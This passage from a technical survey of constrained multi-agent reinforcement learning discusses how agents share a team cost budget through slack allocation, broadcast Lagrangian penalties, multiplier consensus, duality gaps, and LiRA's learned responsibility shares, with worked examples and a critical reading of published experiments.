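The lemma can fail whichever agent is chosen as i. It holds in this case for i = 2, but if both robots move to 0.5, it gives an upper limit of 0.55 for either choice of i, while the true cost is 0.75.

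The failure also occurs when the discount factor is above zero. Suppose the robots face the same choice at every step and γ is 0.9, as in the paper's experiments. Robot 2 raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.101, and robot 1 again changes nothing. The expected total cost rises by 0.009, but the lemma with i = 1 bounds the rise at about 0.0016.

The proof in the full paper by Aydeniz and colleagues has an error in its first inequality. The proof starts from Schulman's result for joint policies, in which every agent's action comes from its new policy. It then substitutes the surrogate for agent i alone, without justification. The later steps, which replace one measure of distance with another and split the KL divergence by agent, are sound. Replacing L_C(π̄_i) with the sum of the sequential surrogates would repair both the lemma and the proof.

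The proof closely follows Gu and colleagues' proof for separate costs, which makes a similar replacement. With separate costs, the replacement is valid when the discount factor is zero, because only the immediate cost counts and it depends only on agent i's action. A team cost depends on every agent's action even at the current step, so the replacement is not justified in general for any discount factor.

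The mistake affects the theory more than the algorithm that Aydeniz and colleagues tested. That algorithm uses a clipped update with one multiplier for the team and never calculates the bound, so its experimental results don't depend on the lemma.

### Dividing the slack in advance

One remedy is to give each agent a fixed part of the slack before anyone moves. Another is to let the agents go in turn and pass on whatever remains. Both satisfy the joint constraint in the four-agent example:

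| Rule | Changes from a cost of 40 | New cost | Changes from a cost of 60 | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent uses the whole slack | +10, +10, +10, +10 | 80 | −10, −10, −10, −10 | 20 |
| Equal parts in advance | +2.5, +2.5, +2.5, +2.5 | 50 | −2.5, −2.5, −2.5, −2.5 | 50 |
| Pass on what is left | +10, 0, 0, 0 | 50 | −10, 0, 0, 0 | 50 |

When the algorithm divides the slack in advance, each agent's share applies to only one update. The algorithm measures the team's slack again before the next update.

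The drawback is that slack can go unused. If only one of the four agents can turn extra cost into reward, it is allowed to use only a quarter of the remaining slack at each update. Three quarters remain after the first update, and using about 90 per cent takes eight. When the team is over the limit, an agent that has no influence on the cost can't remove its 2.5, so the team stays at 52.5.

Dividing the budget unequally would work better. If the agents choose their steps jointly to maximise total reward under a single linearised constraint, each agent's update direction is H_i⁻¹(g_i − v b_i), with the same multiplier v for all of them. MACPO instead computes a separate v for each agent, so two agents can weight the same unit of team cost differently. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues use a common multiplier in their setting, where agents exchange multipliers with their neighbours until they agree.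 In their experiments, agents that learned independently failed to meet a global resource limit because they could not determine how much each should contribute.

Shek, Shi and Tokekar study the similar problem of dividing the trust region among agents. HATRPO, the unconstrained method on which MACPO builds, gives every agent the same KL threshold, which they argue can slow learning and leave it at a local optimum. They propose two ways to divide one global threshold. HATRPO-W sets the individual thresholds by solving an optimisation problem, while HATRPO-G gives priority to the agents with the most improvement per unit of divergence. Their work concerns reward, but a designer could divide slack by the same greedy rule, giving priority to the agents that gain the most reward per unit of cost.

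### Passing on what is left

The simplest sequential scheme updates one agent, then collects new data before updating the next, so every agent starts from a fresh measurement of the team cost. With four agents, this takes four rounds of data where MACPO needs one, which is slow if each round requires running a simulator or a robot.

Alternatively, the algorithm can use a single round of data and subtract each agent's predicted change in cost from the slack before the next agent updates. An agent that lowers the cost adds slack for later agents, and one that doesn't need the slack leaves it unchanged.

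In 2023, Yoshihiro Okawa and colleagues proposed information-sharing constrained policy optimisation (IsCPO), a method of this type for environments with a global cost. According to Zheng and colleagues, it keeps a separate policy for each agent and updates the agents in random order, as MACPO does. Each agent passes information about its optimisation to the agents that follow, so that they can account for the effect of earlier updates on the shared constraint. In the four-agent example, the essential information is the remaining slack, which is zero once the first agent has added 10.

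Zheng and colleagues point out that IsCPO coordinates the agents' updates but does not allocate the violation according to each agent's influence. If agents pass on the remaining slack, the update order largely determines which of them can use it. A random order evens this out over many updates, but within one update the first agent can use up the slack for a small gain in reward when a later agent could have used it for a large one.

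Order also matters when the team is over budget. Suppose the cost is 60 and each of the four agents can remove at most 3 per update. The first three agents face excesses of 10, 7 and 4, which are more than they can remove, so under MACPO's rules they take recovery steps, which ignore reward. The last agent faces an excess of 1 and can still pursue reward while removing it. If the excess were split equally, each agent would have to remove 2.5, and none would need a recovery step. Passing on the slack is more flexible, but it can make the agents that update first give up the most reward.

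### Reweighting the cost advantage

Subtracting predicted changes works to first order, but it misses interactions between agents. In the two-robot example, once robot 1 enters half the time, robot 2's entries add less to the expected cost because robot 1 has often caused the cost already. Raising robot 2's probability of entering by 0.01 used to add 0.009 to the expected cost and now adds only 0.005.

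MACPO already corrects for such interactions in the reward by reweighting the recorded advantages with the ratio of new to old action probabilities. Reweighting a joint cost advantage in the same way would give the next agent the right slope, which for robot 2 is 0.5 instead of 0.9.

The algorithm also has to subtract from the slack the cost that earlier agents have already added, which is the average of the reweighted cost advantages (0.36 after robot 1's move). If it reweighted only the gradient b, every agent would still start with the full slack. Zheng and colleagues write out MACPO's constraint for a shared cost and describe its surrogates as accounting for the preceding agents' updates, but the original pseudocode makes that adjustment only to the reward advantage.

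The ratios multiply from one agent to the next, so the estimates get noisier as the team grows. If nine earlier agents have each changed the probability of their recorded action by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, the combined weight can be anywhere from 0.13 to 5.2, and a few recorded steps may dominate the average. Reweighting actions also doesn't correct for changes in which states the team visits, so the bound still needs its KL term to cover them.

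*Order Matters* (2023) presents agent-by-agent policy optimisation, a related approach for reward. Before each agent's update, the algorithm re-estimates the advantage for the joint policy that includes the preceding agents' changes. It also updates the agents with the largest average absolute advantage first, instead of using a random order. If agents were ranked this way for a shared cost, those whose actions affect the cost most would be the first to use the slack and the first to correct an excess.

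## Giving every agent the whole penalty

Passing slack from one agent to the next is slow, because each agent has to wait for the one before it. A simpler approach is to put one price on the team cost, charge every agent the full amount, and let them all update at once. Diddigi, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, do this in a method called Centralized N-AC. Each agent has its own policy, but the team has a single multiplier λ and a single critic V, which estimates the expected penalised return from each state. In the notation used here, the algorithm computes after every step

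δ = r − λc + γV(s') − V(s)

where s' is the next state. This number estimates how much better the joint action was than the policies' average, and every agent uses the same δ in its own update.

### The broadcast gradient

Broadcasting may look unfair to an agent that had nothing to do with the cost, but on average it gives each agent the right correction. To see why, treat the team as a single learner. The gradient of its Lagrangian L is

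∇L = E[ Σ γ^t ∇log π(a|o) (A_R(s, a) − λA_C(s, a)) ]

Since the joint policy is a product of the agents' policies, its logarithm is a sum:

log π(a|o) = log π_1(a_1|o_1) + … + log π_n(a_n|o_n)

Agent i's parameters θ_i appear in only one of these terms, so

∇_θi L = E[ Σ γ^t ∇_θi log π_i(a_i|o_i) (A_R(s, a) − λA_C(s, a)) ]

The formula uses the whole team's cost advantage without scaling it by agent i's share. In a common-reward team, the broadcast cost therefore gives each agent the exact gradient of the joint Lagrangian.

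The two robots from the previous section make this concrete. Each enters a marked zone with probability 0.1, and the team cost is 1 if at least one enters. For robot 1's probability of entering, the gradient formula reduces to a difference between two averages:

E[c | robot 1 enters] − E[c | robot 1 stays out] = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

This is the true gradient of the expected cost. Robot 1's penalty includes entries by robot 2, but the subtraction removes any part of the cost that doesn't depend on robot 1's choice, so an agent that doesn't influence the cost has an expected cost gradient of zero.

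If agents have their own rewards, an agent that receives r_i − λc ignores its effect on the others' rewards. Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, study games in which a single function Φ changes by exactly as much as any agent's expected reward when that agent alone changes its policy. They prove that Φ − λ(J_C − d) does the same for the penalised rewards, so a broadcast cost keeps the agents working on a common objective. However, Φ need not be the sum of the agents' rewards, which Cao and colleagues use to judge the outcome in CityLearn.

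### Noise from the other agents

An algorithm has to estimate the gradient from samples, and every sample of a broadcast cost includes the effects of all agents' actions. Suppose n robots each enter the zone with probability 1/2, and the cost is now the number of robots that enter. The true slope for each robot is 1. To estimate it, robot i subtracts the average cost, n/2, from the sampled cost and multiplies the difference by 2 if it entered or by −2 if it stayed out. Its own action always contributes 1 to the estimate, while every other robot's action contributes +1 or −1 with equal probability.

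The estimate is therefore 1 plus the sum of n − 1 fair coin flips, and its variance is n − 1. To bring the standard error down to 0.1, a team of two needs 100 samples, a team of ten needs 900 and a team of a hundred needs 9,900. A perfect critic for the joint action wouldn't remove this noise, because the predicted cost Q_C(s, a) also depends on the other robots' actions.

The remedy is to subtract a baseline, a number b(s, a_−i) that may depend on the state and on the other agents' actions a_−i but not on agent i's own action. The baseline's average contribution to the gradient is

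Σ π_i(a_i|o_i) ∇log π_i(a_i|o_i) b(s, a_−i) = b(s, a_−i) ∇ Σ π_i(a_i|o_i) = 0

where the sums run over agent i's actions. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. This argument relies on the agents choosing their actions independently. In the example, if robot i subtracts the number of other robots that entered, plus its own average of 1/2, all the noise disappears and a single sample gives exactly 1.

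Parnika, Diddigi and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Actor-Critic algorithm for Multi-Agent Constrained Co-operative Reinforcement Learning*, use a baseline of this kind. So do Kahe and Kebriaei (2024), in *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, who average over agent i's possible actions while holding the others' fixed:

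A_i(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ π_i(a_i'|o_i) Q(s, a_i', a_−i)

Here Q is the expected penalised return. (Counterfactual baselines, which a later section covers, apply the same idea.)

An inaccurate baseline only leaves more noise in the gradient, but an inaccurate estimate of Q(s, a) can bias it. A joint critic also has more to learn as the team grows. Kahe and Kebriaei's test problem has a million combinations of state and joint action, with only five agents, ten actions per agent and ten states.

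Parnika and colleagues address this with attention, a mechanism that lets a critic learn which agents' information matters most. They use separate critics for the penalised return and the constraint cost. For a warehouse robot, the position of the goods matters most for collecting them, while the distance to other robots matters most for avoiding collisions.

### Equal corrections and unequal weights

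A baseline does not change the expected correction, so the team can still overshoot when every agent corrects a problem that one could have solved, as the four agents with a budget of 50 did. Smaller steps reduce this overshoot because each agent's gradient is correct only for a small change with the other agents' policies held fixed.

Smaller steps do not help when the agents need to take different roles. Suppose two robots meet at a doorway, where each can go or wait. The team gets a reward of 1 for each robot that goes, and a cost of 1 if both go. If they go with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is p + q and the expected cost is pq. The cost budget is 0.25. The gradients of the Lagrangian are 1 − λq for robot 1 and 1 − λp for robot 2.

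If the robots start with the same probability of going, they receive the same correction and stay equal, settling at p = q = 0.5 with a multiplier of 2 and a reward of 1. If robot 1 always went and robot 2 went a quarter of the time, the cost would be the same but the reward would be 1.25. Robots with separate policies may still find this arrangement by accident. If one happens to go slightly more often, the other has more reason to wait, so the difference grows.

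The designer could create it by reweighting the cost. If agent i's cost advantage has a weight w_i, its expected update becomes

∇_i J − λw_i ∇_i J_C

where ∇_i is the gradient with respect to agent i's parameters. With weights of 0.5 for robot 1 and 1.5 for robot 2, robot 2 gives way more readily, and the robots move towards the better arrangement.

Unequal weights can also make the result worse. Suppose two buildings in a common-reward team must cut their draw by 2 kW in total, and a cut of x kW by either one lowers the team's reward by x²/2. Each building cuts until its marginal loss of reward, x, equals its penalty per kW, λw_i. With equal weights, both cut 1 kW and the team loses 1 in reward. With weights of 1.5 and 0.5, they cut 1.5 and 0.5 kW, and the loss rises to 1.25. The total cut is still 2 kW because the multiplier responds to the whole team's constraint cost. In general, a constrained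 optimum where no policy is at the edge of its range requires ∇_i J = λ∇_i J_C for every agent with the same λ, and unequal weights usually break this condition.

Equal weights of any size leave the solution unchanged. If each of n agents receives 1/n of the cost, the multiplier has to become n times as large, which may take longer. Unequal weights need a better justification, such as breaking a tie or correcting for rewards that differ between agents. The learned responsibility shares of Cao and colleagues are unequal weights of this kind. If the weights also vary with the state or the action, as those of Zheng and colleagues do, the updates may not follow the gradient of any single objective.

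### One multiplier or several

Agents can also end up with unequal weights by accident if each keeps its own multiplier. In Independent N-AC, another method that Diddigi and colleagues propose, every agent has its own policy, critics and multiplier, and all receive the same team cost. If all agents measure that cost identically, each update changes every multiplier by the same amount, β(J_C − d), as long as none reaches zero. Multipliers that start equal therefore stay equal, and the method acts like one with a common multiplier. Multipliers that start at 0.2 and 0.5 would keep their difference of 0.3 until the smaller one reached zero. Further decreases would then lower only the larger one, so the difference would shrink.

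Each agent in Independent N-AC estimates the cost with its own critic, so the agents' multipliers can drift apart. If one critic's estimate is consistently 0.1 too high, that agent's multiplier rises by 0.1β relative to the others at every update. MAPPO-Lagrangian's multipliers can also drift apart on a shared cost, because its update includes a term S_i that differs between agents. When a central trainer already measures the team cost, using one multiplier for all agents avoids this drift.

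Some teams have no central trainer, and each agent can measure only its own part of the cost. Suppose two agents share a budget of 2 and incur costs of 1.5 and 0.5, so the team is exactly on budget. If each agent compares its own cost with half the budget, the first agent's multiplier rises by 0.5β at every update and the second's falls by 0.5β. If the agents average their multipliers after each update, these changes cancel.

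In Kahe and Kebriaei's method, each agent replaces its multiplier with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours', then adjusts the result using its own cost. Kahe and Kebriaei prove that the disagreement between multipliers shrinks to zero if the network is sufficiently connected and the step sizes decrease suitably. The agents also average their critics' parameters, so each can estimate how its actions affect the whole team's penalised return.

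A test on a market game with five producers illustrates why agents need both kinds of averaging. The constraint limits the average of five local costs, each a fixed multiple of the market price, and the fifth producer's multiple is zero. If that producer used only its own cost, it would lower its multiplier to zero and ignore the constraint, even though its output affects the price and therefore the other producers' costs. In the experiment, the five multipliers converged to a common value and the violation stayed near zero.

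As printed, however, Kahe and Kebriaei's theorem about where the common multiplier settles requires every agent's own cost to equal the limit whenever the multiplier is strictly inside its allowed range. The fifth producer can't meet this condition because its cost is always zero. The condition should apply to the average cost instead.

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues let agents keep adjusting and averaging their multipliers after training. Each policy takes the current multiplier as an input, so it can react to a change in price without retraining. The remaining disagreement between the multipliers has a bound proportional to

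α σ ρ^k / (1 − ρ^k)

where α is the step size, σ limits how far the agents' costs differ from their average, k is the number of averaging rounds per update, and ρ is a number below 1 that is smaller for better-connected networks.

They tested the method on buildings with batteries and solar panels, limiting grid use to 27 per cent of peak demand. Without averaging, the buildings stayed under the limit only by postponing some of their demand indefinitely, and the multipliers of two high-demand buildings rose to their cap of 15. With averaging, the multipliers converged and the buildings met their demand. The cost was within 0.2 per cent of a centralised controller's, and the method scaled to 1,000 agents.

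Songtao Lu and colleagues published an earlier method in 2021. According to Kahe and Kebriaei, it assumes that the agents are alike and makes them agree on their policies as well as on the penalty weight. That would not suit the doorway example, where the robots do best with different policies. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues note that the method was tested with at most five agents.

### When no price is enough

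Even if all agents agree on the multiplier and have perfect gradients, there may be no multiplier that leads them to the best policy under the constraint. For any multiplier λ, the Lagrangian's maximum is at least as high as the best reward achievable within the budget, because a policy within the budget has nonnegative slack. The duality gap is the smallest difference between these two values over all λ. If the gap is positive and the best policy within the budget uses all of it, that policy does not maximise the Lagrangian for any λ.

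*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero for a single agent if rewards are bounded and some policy meets the constraints with room to spare. The proof uses the occupation measure, the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair. Expected reward and cost are linear in these shares. A single agent can realise any mixture of two occupation measures with one policy, so the set of possible measures is convex.

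Agents with independent policies cannot realise every mixture. To see this, give the robots at the marked zone a job that needs both of them, and let them make a single decision with a budget of 0.5:

| Robots that enter | Reward | Cost | Reward − λ × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 − λ |
| One | 0 | 1 | −λ |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robots could watch the same coin flip, they would both enter on heads and both stay out on tails. Their expected reward and cost would each be 0.5. With separate coins, one robot would enter alone half the time, raising the expected cost to 0.75. The best independent policies within the budget have each robot enter with probability 1 − √0.5, or about 0.293, which gives an expected reward of only 0.086.

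No value of λ leads to these probabilities. If λ is below 1, the penalised reward is highest when both robots always enter, and the cost is 1. If λ is above 1, it is highest when neither enters, and the cost is 0. At λ = 1 these two outcomes tie, and both give a higher penalised reward than any independent mixture. The Lagrangian's maximum there is 0.5, so the duality gap is 0.5 − 0.086, or about 0.41.

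If the algorithm finds the best policies for every value of the multiplier, the multiplier moves back and forth across 1, and the robots switch between always entering and never entering. Their cost may average 0.5 over training, but each policy either exceeds the budget or earns no reward. Agents that follow their own gradients can get stuck. If both robots always enter, neither can lower the cost by withdrawing alone, so neither withdraws, however large the multiplier gets. If neither enters, a robot that enters alone adds cost but earns no reward.

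Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that the duality gap is positive exactly when every optimal joint policy requires agents to correlate their actions. In their example, the gap is 3/4. The gap comes from combining constraints with independent policies. A team without constraints always has a deterministic optimal policy, which independent agents can follow. A constraint may make randomness necessary, and independent agents can't correlate their random choices.

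This limits what Lagrangian training can guarantee. Chen and colleagues bound its constraint violation, but the bound includes a term of twice the duality gap that more training doesn't remove. They also propose an algorithm without multipliers. Whenever the team violates a constraint by more than a set tolerance, all agents train only to reduce that violation, and otherwise they train to increase the reward. In the example with the gap of 3/4, this algorithm gets close to the best policy from suitable starting points, while the Lagrangian method's policy violates the constraints at every iteration. In another of their examples, the Lagrangian method finds the best policy in one iteration, but the switching algorithm never meets the constraint from certain starting points.

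Alatur and colleagues also prove that the gap can be positive, and propose changing one agent's policy at a time. Starting from a joint policy within the budget, each agent computes its best policy under the constraint while the others stay fixed. Only the agent with the largest improvement then switches to its new policy. The team stays within the budget throughout and reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain much by changing its policy alone within the constraint.

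Such an equilibrium may be far from the best policy. If the two robots start with probabilities of 0.1, one raises its probability to 0.444 and uses up the budget. The reward is then 0.044, about half of what independent policies could achieve. If both start at zero, neither ever raises its probability.

A multiplier is enough in the setting of Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, where agents don't affect one another's states and the team's reward and cost are sums over agents. A shared coin wouldn't help there, because the expected value of a sum doesn't depend on whether its parts are correlated. Kahe and Kebriaei allow agents to interact and acknowledge that the gap can be positive, but their convergence proof assumes that each set of multipliers leads to exactly one policy. In the zone example, gradient learning with the same multiplier can end with both robots entering or with neither.

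Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*, appear to contradict these results. They state that the duality gap is zero for teams whose agents randomise independently, based on their own histories and any shared observations. The zone example is a counterexample, because their model allows a task in which only the first decision matters. Their proof applies a minimax theorem that requires a convex set of policies, but their set contains only independent mixtures, so it excludes an equal mixture of "both enter" and "neither enters".

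The argument works if the team may randomise jointly, meaning that one shared random draw at the start selects a policy for every agent, and each agent then acts on its own information. In a later paper, *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies*, Khan and Subramanian (2025) write that joint randomisation is in general necessary for a zero gap. They also prove that, when the number of possible observations is finite, a single draw at the start can achieve everything that could be achieved by a coordinator that uses only the information all agents share and randomises its instructions at every step.

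A multiplier that keeps changing after training could serve as the shared signal in a repeated task. If both robots enter whenever λ is below 1, they incur a cost and the multiplier rises. Once it is above 1, they stay out and it falls again. Over many rounds they enter together about half the time, as they would with a shared coin flip. The robots' copies of the multiplier must agree closely, because if one is just below 1 and the other just above, one robot enters alone and the team incurs the cost without the reward.

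## Learning each agent's share of a common penalty

When agents have rewards of their own, a designer may have a reason to charge them unequally for the same cost. Cao and colleagues describe two delivery robots that meet at a narrow corridor. One carries an urgent package and the other is on its way to collect one. Either robot can avoid a collision by yielding, but a delay costs more if the loaded robot waits. With equal penalties, both may wait. Their method, Lagrangian Responsibility Allocation (LiRA), learns which division of the penalty leads to the highest welfare, defined as a weighted sum of the agents' expected rewards:

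W = Σ α_i J_i

The designer fixes the positive weights α_i in advance.

### One price, unequal shares

LiRA penalizes agent i by Nλρ_i per unit of team cost c, where N is the number of agents and the responsibility shares ρ_i add up to 1. The agent trains on the reward r_i − Nλρ_i c. The common multiplier λ still responds only to the team's cost. If new shares raise that cost above its limit, λ rises, and every agent's penalty rises in proportion to its share. Separate multipliers for each agent would stay equal if they started equal and responded to the same cost, so they would not make the penalties unequal. With several constraints, each has its own multiplier and its own set of shares.

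### Many equilibria at the same cost

Shares matter because a shared limit usually leaves many stable outcomes. In a generalised Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour within the room the others leave it. *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* (Hall, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) gives the example of two electric cars that charge from a supply of 1 unit. Every split from (0.182, 0.818) to (0.818, 0.182) is an equilibrium because neither car would do better with less, and neither can take more without breaking the limit.

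The standard way to index these outcomes comes from *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (Rosen, 1965). In a normalised equilibrium, the agents' multipliers for the shared constraint are in fixed ratios, which are LiRA's shares. Under suitable conditions, each set of ratios determines exactly one equilibrium.

A small game from the appendix of Cao and colleagues shows the effect. Agent i chooses a number u_i and would like it to equal b_i, but the agents share a limit on their total:

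J_i = −½ (u_i − b_i)²

C = ½ (u_1 + u_2)² ≤ d

Let b = (3, 1), d = 2 and the welfare weights be (1, 3). Without a limit, the agents would choose 3 and 1, at a cost of 8. To bring the cost down to 2, their total has to fall from 4 to 2. Each agent stops adjusting where its marginal loss equals its penalty:

b_i − u_i = 2λρ_i (u_1 + u_2)

Adding the two equations gives 2 = 4λ, so λ is 0.5 and agent i gives up 2ρ_i.

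| Shares | Actions | Cost | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2 | 2, 0 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 3/4, 1/4 | 1.5, 0.5 | 2 | −1.125 | −0.125 | −1.5 |

Both rows have the same cost and differ only in the sacrifice. Shares of 3/4 and 1/4 are also optimal here, because welfare is highest when each agent's share is proportional to 1/α_i.

The main theorem of Cao and colleagues generalises this example. Each set of positive shares determines one equilibrium, which changes smoothly with the shares, while every binding constraint stays exactly at its budget. If welfare has a nonzero slope at the current shares, some nearby shares give higher welfare at the same cost. The theorem requires each agent's reward to be concave in its own parameters and the cost to be convex in everyone's. It also requires the same constraints to bind throughout, and strong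 monotonicity, which rules out a second equilibrium for the same shares.

Deep policy networks violate these conditions, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. Convexity can fail even without a network. In the doorway example, where two robots go with probabilities p and q, the expected cost pq is not jointly convex in p and q. For such problems, the theorem motivates LiRA but does not provide a guarantee.

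### When equal shares are already best

At the best point on the limit, every agent i satisfies

Σ_j α_j ∇_i J_j = κ ∇_i J_C

with one number κ for the whole team. If the numbers differed, moving some of the burden from one agent to another would raise welfare at the same cost. An agent that trains on its own reward stops somewhere else, where

∇_i J_i = Nλρ_i ∇_i J_C

If no agent's behaviour affects another agent's reward, the two conditions agree when ρ_i is proportional to 1/α_i, as in the game above. If the welfare weights are also equal, the best shares are equal, and LiRA has nothing to learn at equilibrium. Hall and colleagues state this result for convex games, where the equilibrium with equal multipliers minimises the sum of the agents' costs if those costs are separate.

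Kulkarni (2019), in *The Efficiency of Generalized Nash and Variational Equilibria*, proves the same for agents that divide a limited resource. In those games, equilibria with unequal multipliers can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total utility, for instance when most of the resource goes to an agent that hardly values it. But when agents affect one another's utility, equilibria with equal multipliers can be just as inefficient.

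So with equal welfare weights, unequal shares can improve an equilibrium of this kind only if agents' actions affect one another's rewards. They do in a second game from Cao and colleagues, where two agents use two resources, each with a limit on total use. Agent 2's use of the first resource helps agent 1, while agent 1's use of it harms agent 2. The effects are reversed for the second resource. With equal shares, each agent gets half of each resource and a reward of −0.25. If agent 1 instead bears 3/4 of the penalty for the first limit and 1/4 of the penalty for the second, both rewards rise to −0.1875.

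An economic model of Belgium has the same structure. In *Towards an understanding of tradeoffs between regional wealth, tightness of a common environmental constraint*, Boucekkine, Krawczyk and Vallée (2008) model Flanders and Wallonia as competitors under a national cap on energy use. In the calibrated model, total revenue rose and both regions gained when Flanders bore more of the penalty, even though Flanders produced more value per barrel of oil equivalent (about €773, against €588 in Wallonia). Flemish output depended noticeably on Walloon activity in this model. When the economists nearly removed this dependence, total revenue no longer moved in a single direction as the shares changed.

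### What unequal shares do to a common-reward team

In a common-reward team, each agent already takes its effect on the whole team's reward into account, and unequal weights usually lead away from the joint optimum, as they did for the two buildings that had to cut 2 kW. The same happens in the game with b = (3, 1) if both agents receive the same reward:

R = −½ (u_1 − 3)² − 3/2 (u_2 − 1)²

This is the welfare function from before. With equal shares, the agents now choose 1.5 and 0.5 and reach the optimum of −1.5 directly. With shares of 3/4 and 1/4, which helped the two self-interested agents, agent 1 gives up too much. The actions become 1.2 and 0.8, and the team's reward falls to −1.68, although the cost is still 2.

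*A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games* (2012) gives a more general version of the argument. In a potential game, where one function captures every agent's incentives, any equilibrium with equal multipliers is a stationary point of that function under the constraint. Unequal shares can still help when they break a tie, as in the doorway example.

*Learning Safety Burden Allocation by Equilibrium Response* (Cao, 2026) learns shares for cooperative tasks, including the six-joint HalfCheetah. A neural network sets the shares from the current state, so that an agent that can reduce cost with little loss of reward gets a larger share. With exact gradients, though, broadcasting the same cost to every agent would already lead each one to weigh its effect on cost against its effect on the team's reward. If state-dependent shares help such a team, it is probably because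 they break ties or compensate for noisy and unfinished learning.

### Estimating the effect of a share

During training the agents are not at an equilibrium, so LiRA instead searches for the shares that would give the highest welfare after a few more policy updates. One cycle has five steps.

1. The algorithm saves the complete state of training, including policies, critics and the multiplier.
2. It makes M copies and trains each for q updates under the current shares. Every copy collects its own data.
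3. It runs each copy's final policies on fresh episodes and measures welfare with the original rewards, leaving out the penalties.
4. It estimates how welfare would respond to a small change in the shares, and adjusts them.
5. It discards the copies, returns to the saved state, and trains for u real updates under the new shares.

Step 4 uses the gradient

∇V = E[ dW/dφ ] + E[ W Σ s_t ]

where V is the expected welfare after q updates and φ stands for the parameters that set the shares. The first term follows the effect of a share through the recorded updates while keeping the data fixed. The second accounts for the data themselves, because policies that trained under different shares would have visited other states and taken other actions. Here s_t is the gradient of the log-probability of the t-th batch of data. The agents collect the first batch before the shares have influenced anything,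 so this second effect appears only if q is at least 2. To reduce noise, the algorithm subtracts the average welfare of the other copies, which serves as a baseline.

The estimate can favor shares that raise the constraint cost. The equilibrium theorem compares welfare at a fixed cost, but V counts only reward, and in the CityLearn experiment the copies also keep the multiplier fixed. Suppose building C's controller has failed, so C can no longer affect the grid cost. Moving responsibility from A and B to C lowers the penalties on the two buildings that can still respond. If A and B were giving up comfort to save power, they would cool more in the lookahead. Welfare would rise, and so would the cost, which V ignores. The real multiplier would then have to rise to restore the earlier pressure on A and B. LiRA can give every agent a minimum share, which limits this shift of responsibility but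 doesn't remove the incentive for it.

### Four experiments

Cao and colleagues compared LiRA with two baselines: equal shares and a separate multiplier for each agent. In CityLearn, agents try to keep three buildings comfortable under a cap on district power. In MABIM, an inventory simulator, 400 agents each restock one product, and two budgets limit the penalties for rejected orders. In Harvest, seven agents gather a common resource, and in MetaDrive, four cars share a limit on safety events. The researchers used six training seeds for MetaDrive and three for each of the other tasks. The table gives means and standard deviations across seeds.

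| Task and measure | Budget | Equal shares | Separate multipliers | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CityLearn: welfare (thousands) | | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −14.51 ± 1.66 |
| CityLearn: excess power (kWh) | 28.76 | 28.44 ± 5.97 | 28.44 ± 5.97 | 28.73 ± 7.48 |
| MABIM: welfare (millions) | | −596.31 ± 5.00 | −597.27 ± 3.76 | −591.36 ± 4.48 |
| MABIM: first rejection cost (millions) | 20.35 | 21.51 ± 0.25 | 21.56 ± 0.23 | 21.30 ± 0.18 |
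| MABIM: second rejection cost (thousands) | 32.69 | 27.71 ± 2.31 | 27.54 ± 2.21 | 28.68 ± 0.90 |
| Harvest: welfare | | 42.73 ± 12.22 | 44.73 ± 3.79 | 50.27 ± 2.53 |
| Harvest: cost | 68.00 | 33.24 ± 10.08 | 33.38 ± 5.18 | 36.82 ± 2.40 |
| MetaDrive: welfare | | 49.72 ± 22.20 | 60.94 ± 13.45 | 64.26 ± 19.98 |
| MetaDrive: events per 1,000 steps | 1.00 | 1.017 ± 0.343 | 1.337 ± 1.466 | 0.890 ± 0.407 |

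LiRA has the highest mean welfare in every task. Its gain over equal shares is 29 per cent in MetaDrive, 18 per cent in Harvest, 14 per cent in CityLearn and less than 1 per cent in MABIM. But the runs vary a lot. If we treat them as independent, each gain is only 1.0 to 1.3 times its standard error, so none would be convincing alone. Comparing runs with the same seed might give a clearer result. All four gains are positive, which is some further evidence, but this would happen one time in sixteen if each gain were equally likely to be positive or negative.

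Some violations also don't show up in the averages. In MABIM, every method exceeds the first budget, LiRA by 4.7 per cent and equal shares by 5.7 per cent. LiRA's mean cost is within budget in CityLearn and MetaDrive, but the spread is so large that at least one run in each must have exceeded the budget. The published mean and standard deviation imply that at least one CityLearn run reached about 33 kWh.

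Harvest is a poor test of how to divide a penalty, because the team uses only about half its budget. At an equilibrium with slack, the multiplier is zero and the shares have no effect. In this experiment, the multiplier starts at 0.3 and has a step size of 0.05. If the update used the episode's cost and budget without rescaling, a single episode with a cost of 33 would bring the multiplier to zero. The shares could then have affected only early training. Cao and colleagues describe the gain as better use of the budget, which differs from choosing a better equilibrium at the same cost.

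### Inside the CityLearn result

CityLearn comes closest to the comparison in the theorem, because the mean cost hardly changes and sits just below the budget. For one seed, Cao and colleagues followed all three buildings through an evaluation of 719 steps:

| Compared with equal shares | Building 1 | Building 2 | Building 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the penalty (equal: 0.333) | 0.395 | 0.387 | 0.218 |
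| Change in reward (thousands) | +4.43 | +0.48 | −0.03 |
| Change in electricity (kWh) | −37.6 | −32.7 | −18.9 |

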